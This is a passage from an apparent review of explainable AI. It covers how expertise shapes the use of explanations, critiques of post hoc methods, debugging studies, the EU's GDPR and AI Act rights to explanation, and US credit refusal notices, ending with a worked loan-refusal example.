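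In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop sorting people into experts and novices. A single scale from novice to expert leaves out much of what people know, especially from experience. Sorting by role works no better, since a doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations.

They propose asking what kind of knowledge a person has and what it is about. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from learning to use tools and methods, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the domain, or the setting in which people use the model, including its social background. For a bank's loan model, the nine combinations might look like this:

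| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using standard software to train a model | Knowing which settings tend to work |
| Domain (lending) | Theories of credit risk | Assessing a credit file | Remembering borrowers who defaulted |
| Setting | The history of banks refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods | Familiarity with other automated services | Having lived in such a neighbourhood |

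Suresh and colleagues also separate what people know from what they need. People who work with a model or are affected by its decisions may be better placed to notice its errors than its developers, who often suffer no direct consequences from them. Yet researchers usually treat debugging as a developer's concern.

Ehsan's students knew far more about AI than the online workers, yet they put more faith in the numbers. The framework makes sense of this result, which a single scale of AI knowledge would predict wrongly. The students had formal knowledge of machine learning but probably little experience of numbers that look informative and turn out not to be. The *Titanic* novices were similar, and described their methods as if reading from a textbook. The *Titanic* experts had more practical experience with models, but this did not stop them from misjudging an explanation tool. They knew such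 tools less well, rating their familiarity at only 4.3 out of 7.

None of these comparisons varied knowledge of the setting, which is a gap in the evidence because such knowledge can be decisive. In the asthma case, someone with medical knowledge could see that the model's rule was odd, but only someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients could explain it. Similarly, an X-ray technician might know that one type of hospital tag goes on patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and so understand why the tag predicts pneumonia.

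The X-ray study shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one kind of knowledge. The radiologists were better at reading X-rays, but they also said they knew more about AI, and people who reported knowing more about AI made more accurate diagnoses.

The framework is better at describing people than at predicting what will help them. Suresh and colleagues tested it by classifying the people described in 58 papers, and found that only two papers mentioned personal knowledge of machine learning. Such a count can help researchers spot neglected audiences. But the framework has nine combinations, so a researcher could use it to explain almost any result afterwards. A stricter test would give the same flawed model to people who know only machine learning, only the domain, both or neither.

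### Does explainable AI fail those who need it most?

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies, argue that the field should give up on explaining black boxes to their users. Among other criticisms, they say that explainable AI fails the people who need it most, such as children and people with little education or low digital literacy. They object to post hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, but accept that the same methods can help developers debug models.

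Afroogh and colleagues cite studies in which explanations matched the model less well for some racial or gender groups than for others, and cases where explanations failed to reveal the social bias behind clearly biased decisions. As part of their wider case against explanations, they also cite the JAMA trial, in which clinicians became less accurate when shown biased predictions with heatmaps. But they leave out that accuracy fell slightly further without the heatmaps, so the trial is evidence that explanations did little to prevent the harm, not that they caused it.

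According to the critique, post hoc methods also face a logical problem because they explain a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model captures the first completely, the first was never really a black box. If it doesn't, a third model must explain how the two are related, and so on without end.

The last step doesn't follow. A developer can measure how far an explanation departs from the model, or test one of the explanation's claims by querying the model, without a third model. Some post hoc methods don't use a simpler model at all. For example, a counterfactual is a claim about the black box's own output, and anyone who can run the model on the altered input can check it.

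Afroogh and colleagues propose that domain experts test and certify AI outputs, so that everyone else can rely on the certification instead of explanations, much as patients take paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Suitable professionals would pass on AI advice to different communities, such as child development specialists for children. Developers would still use LIME and SHAP to study models, but would no longer present the results as reasons for real-world decisions. The proposal also calls for research into when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge.

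One alternative to abandoning explanations is to have experts check them. Afroogh and colleagues object that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only makes it seem more credible. This objection supports testing explanations for faithfulness before experts review them, but it doesn't justify rejecting explanations that pass.

Defenders can also argue that certification can miss flaws. The pneumonia model correctly predicted that asthma patients rarely died, so experts who compared its predictions with what happened might well have certified it. The skin-cancer system that reacted to surgeons' ink had European approval. An explanation gives a certifier something to examine besides the results. The critique would still have developers use explanation methods, so the dispute is partly about who should see the explanations, and the pneumonia case suggests that physicians should. The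 critique is a position paper and reports no trial comparing certification with explanation.

These comparisons don't settle whether the charge is true. The less expert groups did at least as well from explanations in the *Titanic* quiz and the X-ray study, but those groups were data scientists and physicians. The online workers in Ehsan's study were the only lay group, and they just ranked robots. None of the studies included children or people with little education, the people the charge is mainly about.

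### Designing for different audiences

Naqvi and colleagues recommend presenting explanations in layers. Everyone would start with a summary, and those who wanted more detail could see how SHAP calculated its values, how the values change with its settings, and what other methods show. Novices would also get prompts to compare SHAP's explanations with the raw data.

In one study, novices liked simple bar charts and found denser plots cluttered, while experts preferred the dense plots and considered the bar charts too simple. Layered explanations that start with a bar chart and then offer denser plots would suit both preferences. But preferences are a poor guide to what people need to find a flaw. A bar chart can hide a fault in how a model combines two features, and a novice who stopped at the first layer would miss it. Novices became more accurate with the dense plots during a session of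 about an hour, so giving them a little practice may be better than sparing them the difficulty.

Dialogue lets the listener decide how detailed an explanation should be. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman said that a proper answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to another question. A system that answers questions must also detect when the listener has misunderstood. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that did this, and lay people learned more about the limits of an explanation from using it than from seeing the explanation alone.

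A third option is to build separate tools. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews. The interviewees looked for cues such as details of personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers then had a language model explain a detector's verdicts in these terms. In a test with 166 people, these explanations got higher ratings than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction and trust.

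This kind of tailoring is risky when the goal is to find flaws. If the detector relied mostly on the length of a review, an explanation written around cues that people already consider sensible might never mention length, and readers would still be satisfied. A tool for lay people can use their vocabulary, but it must also be able to report a reason they would find absurd.

Differences in expertise could also be useful within a team. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that experts and novices record their interpretations of a chart separately before comparing them, so that experts don't talk novices out of what the novices noticed. In their study, the two groups often drew different conclusions from the same chart. A novice who reads every chart closely might report an odd one that an expert would have skipped, and the expert could then test whether the data, the model or SHAP was responsible.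 The researchers only observed people working alone, so whether such pairs would find more flaws is unknown.

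## How explanations are used at work and required by law

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would see an explanation, but in a company somebody has to decide whether to produce one and who should get it. Interviews and observation can show how people make these choices, and legal texts show what organisations must disclose. None of these sources can show whether people would have found fewer flaws without the explanations.

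### Engineers first

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at organisations that use machine learning. They found that explanations mainly served engineers, who usually used them to debug the models they worked on, and seldom reached the people those models affected. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) point out that the developers of image models in these interviews mentioned only saliency maps, which they used to understand wrong predictions or to spot spurious cues.

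Interviews depend on what people choose to report, and these are more than six years old. They still help describe who had access to explanations before the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 on what an explanation for an applicant must contain.

To study debugging, Balayn and colleagues first interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would check an image model. None used the automatic debugging methods that researchers had developed, and most did not test their first guess about the cause of a problem. The team then built a debugging program and watched 18 people with machine-learning experience use it for an hour each. The participants had to take over a bird classifier from a departed intern and decide whether a company could deploy it.

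The researchers had chosen training pictures that gave the classifier several flaws. Every picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other picture did, so the model used cacti to identify the species. The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model confused the yellow females with goldfinches. It identified hooded mergansers by the water around them, which usually worked because the test pictures had water too. The program displayed saliency maps, words that crowd workers had used to describe the highlighted parts, and statistics on how often the model relied on each of these features.

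Participants scored one point for identifying a flaw and a suitable remedy, and half a point for the flaw alone. The average score was 3.5, and some experienced participants reached seven. But the researchers helped by discussing four specific failures with everyone after a period of free exploration. Their charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two flaws and had little interest in examining which features the model used. Everyone had explanations, so the scores don't show how much the explanations contributed.

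Most participants began with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others, and investigated the mistakes it showed. They did not consider that the model might be right for a bad reason unless the researchers prompted them, although some found such a flaw by chance while comparing wrong predictions with right ones. Engineers who work this way could easily approve an X-ray model that relies on a hospital's tag, because its confusion matrix would show few mistakes.

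Explanations also led some participants to the wrong conclusion. Some assumed that anything the model relied on in its correct predictions must be a good reason. Others settled on a cause after looking at very few pictures and proposed a fix that would not have worked. People with more experience of image models generally found more flaws. Most of them kept to saliency maps, which they already knew, while less experienced participants explored other kinds of explanation more freely.

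### Symptoms and signs

A language model produces free text, so its failures don't fit neatly into a confusion matrix. Beekman (2026) borrows terms from medicine to investigate these failures in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A symptom is an undesirable output that a person can see directly. A sign usually takes an instrument or expert knowledge to detect, and may come from an explanation method. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of symptoms and signs that has an explanation.

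Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan files, and one summary gives the wrong income. The wrong income is a symptom, and attribution scores that point to a co-signer's payslip are a sign. If the same thing happens in other files with a co-signer, the developer has found a failure pattern, and therefore a model flaw rather than a single error. Beekman also distinguishes what a model should know for its task from what it actually knows, so that developers can compare the evidence with an expectation.

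Eight practitioners tried a prototype toolkit based on this framework, on tasks that involved summarising and simplifying text. All of them ran the model first to see how it normally performed. They then compared runs and combined several samples, metrics and explanations before trusting a conclusion. Three things stopped them from going deeper:

- They had too little guidance on what a method's output meant and what to do about it.
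- The toolkit did not support refining a test step by step.
- The computing platform had limits that it did not make clear.

Beekman's evaluation covers how people worked and how they rated the toolkit, so it doesn't show that the framework helps them find more flaws. The first obstacle in that study also appeared in the study by Balayn and colleagues, where participants without experience of image models often had every explanation they needed on the screen but did not know where to start. In both studies, advice on how to use the existing explanations would have helped these people more than another explanation method.

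AI agents could do some of the searching for flaws, as GPT-6 Astra did when it audited the stroke models. But that was an experiment with planted flaws, so it provides little evidence of how often developers rely on agents for this at work.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. People subject to such a decision can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory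 passage.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her indicated very good creditworthiness, according to heise's *ECJ*, so they could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court had already found that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. A second court, in Vienna, had to enforce that decision and asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

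The phone operator, not the credit agency, had refused the contract, but this made no difference. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company's explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*,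 a legal commentary, calls this a good method.

In effect, the Court requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The ruling doesn't specify how to test faithfulness, which is harder to check from outside than understandability.

The Vienna court had considered ordering much more disclosure. According to CDBF, this included the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores other people had received under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With the other people's scores, she could have checked whether the agency treated similar customers alike. The Court of Justice did not give her a direct right to such material. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may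 see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

A company therefore cannot use secrecy as an excuse for telling a customer nothing, but she may never see the comparison that could reveal a biased model. The legal process is also slow. The Court of Justice took three years to answer the Vienna court's questions of February 2022, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

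The EU has since debated a proposal to weaken the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights organisation EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the proposal.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A bank may let a model calculate the risk but leave the decision to a loan officer. If she really weighs the case herself, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses covered.

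According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it.

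It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that amendments adopted in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 has no separate date and the amendments did not change it, so formally it already applies. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, postponed to 2 December 2027 both the rules for classifying such systems as high-risk and most of the duties of the companies that build and use them.

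The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exemption would let a private bank keep its present scoring model unchanged and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, even after 2027. A customer could argue that the legislators deliberately left Article 86 alone when they postponed other rules. Until a court decides, applicants have a stronger claim under the GDPR wherever it covers their case.

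*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's standard for explanations under the GDPR should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC wants companies to explain decisions covered by that article without being asked. If the explanation suggests a breach of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, the consumer could complain to a market surveillance authority.

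This would connect the person who notices a problem with someone who can order a repair. But the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight are among those postponed to December 2027, so a complaint made before then would have little legal basis. BEUC also expects a lot from an explanation of one decision, since such an explanation rarely shows whether the training data were biased.

### Refusal notices in the United States

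US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score.

Lenders generally list no more than four reasons for denying credit, often taken from a standard set. One example is "Balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits". An applicant can compare this with her card statements, but she can't tell from it how low the balances would have to be.

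A lender that uses a black-box model also needs a way to work out the principal reasons for a decision. If it picks the features with the highest attribution scores, the reasons in the notice may depend on the attribution method it chose, since different methods often rank different features at the top.

### One refusal, two points of view

BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the information people need depends on the right they want to use. Someone who wants a mistake corrected needs to see the errors in their data, while someone challenging discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

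Both can matter in a single refusal. Suppose the loan model from the earlier examples also adds 0.15 to the predicted risk of everyone in one postcode, and the bank lends only when the predicted risk is below 0.40. A woman in that postcode with a low income and hardly any debt applies for a loan. Her file wrongly lists someone else's large loan.

| | File with the mistake | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
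| Starting risk | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0 |
| Low income and high debt together | 0.20 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Predicted risk | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Decision | Refused | Refused |

An engineer who looks up the first refusal sees Shapley values of 0.40 for debt, 0.20 for income and 0.15 for the postcode. The score for debt looks sensible because the model has treated the recorded loan like any other, and nothing on the screen shows that the loan belongs to someone else. The applicant may receive a notice that gives high debt as the main reason. She can see at once that this is wrong because she knows her own finances, even if she knows nothing about machine learning.

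The bank corrects the file and refuses her again. The postcode is now the largest contribution, so a faithful list of principal reasons should put it first. But the bank could instead send her a counterfactual: "If your income had not been low, you would have got the loan." This is true, since her risk would have been 0.35, but she would also have got the loan at another address, where her risk would have been 0.30. If the bank may choose between the two explanations, it can avoid mentioning the postcode. She may then conclude that the postcode played no part, a mistake lay people often make with counterfactuals. The Court's requirement to describe which data the company used, and how, should prevent this if the bank follows it.

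Even if the applicant learns that her postcode affected the decision, she can't tell how the bank treats people with similar finances elsewhere. The engineer can find out with one query that groups decisions by postcode. It would show that, among applicants with low incomes and little debt, the model refuses everyone in her postcode and accepts everyone outside it, assuming no other postcode has the same penalty.

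The engineer may never run that query. The practitioners Balayn and colleagues watched started from visible mistakes, and a wrongly refused loan isn't visible as a mistake because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. To find the bias, the engineer must decide to compare groups of applicants even though the accuracy figures give no reason to.

Some flaws can escape both the borrower who is refused a loan and the engineer who checks the model. For example, if a credit agency lists every loan repaid to a certain lender as still open, each former borrower who checks the reasons for a refusal finds one wrong entry, while the engineer sees many ordinary debts. The pattern becomes visible when the complaints are compared. If the bank only corrects each file and closes the case, it will keep refusing other borrowers because of the same error, unless someone counts the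 corrections and tells the engineer which lender they have in common.
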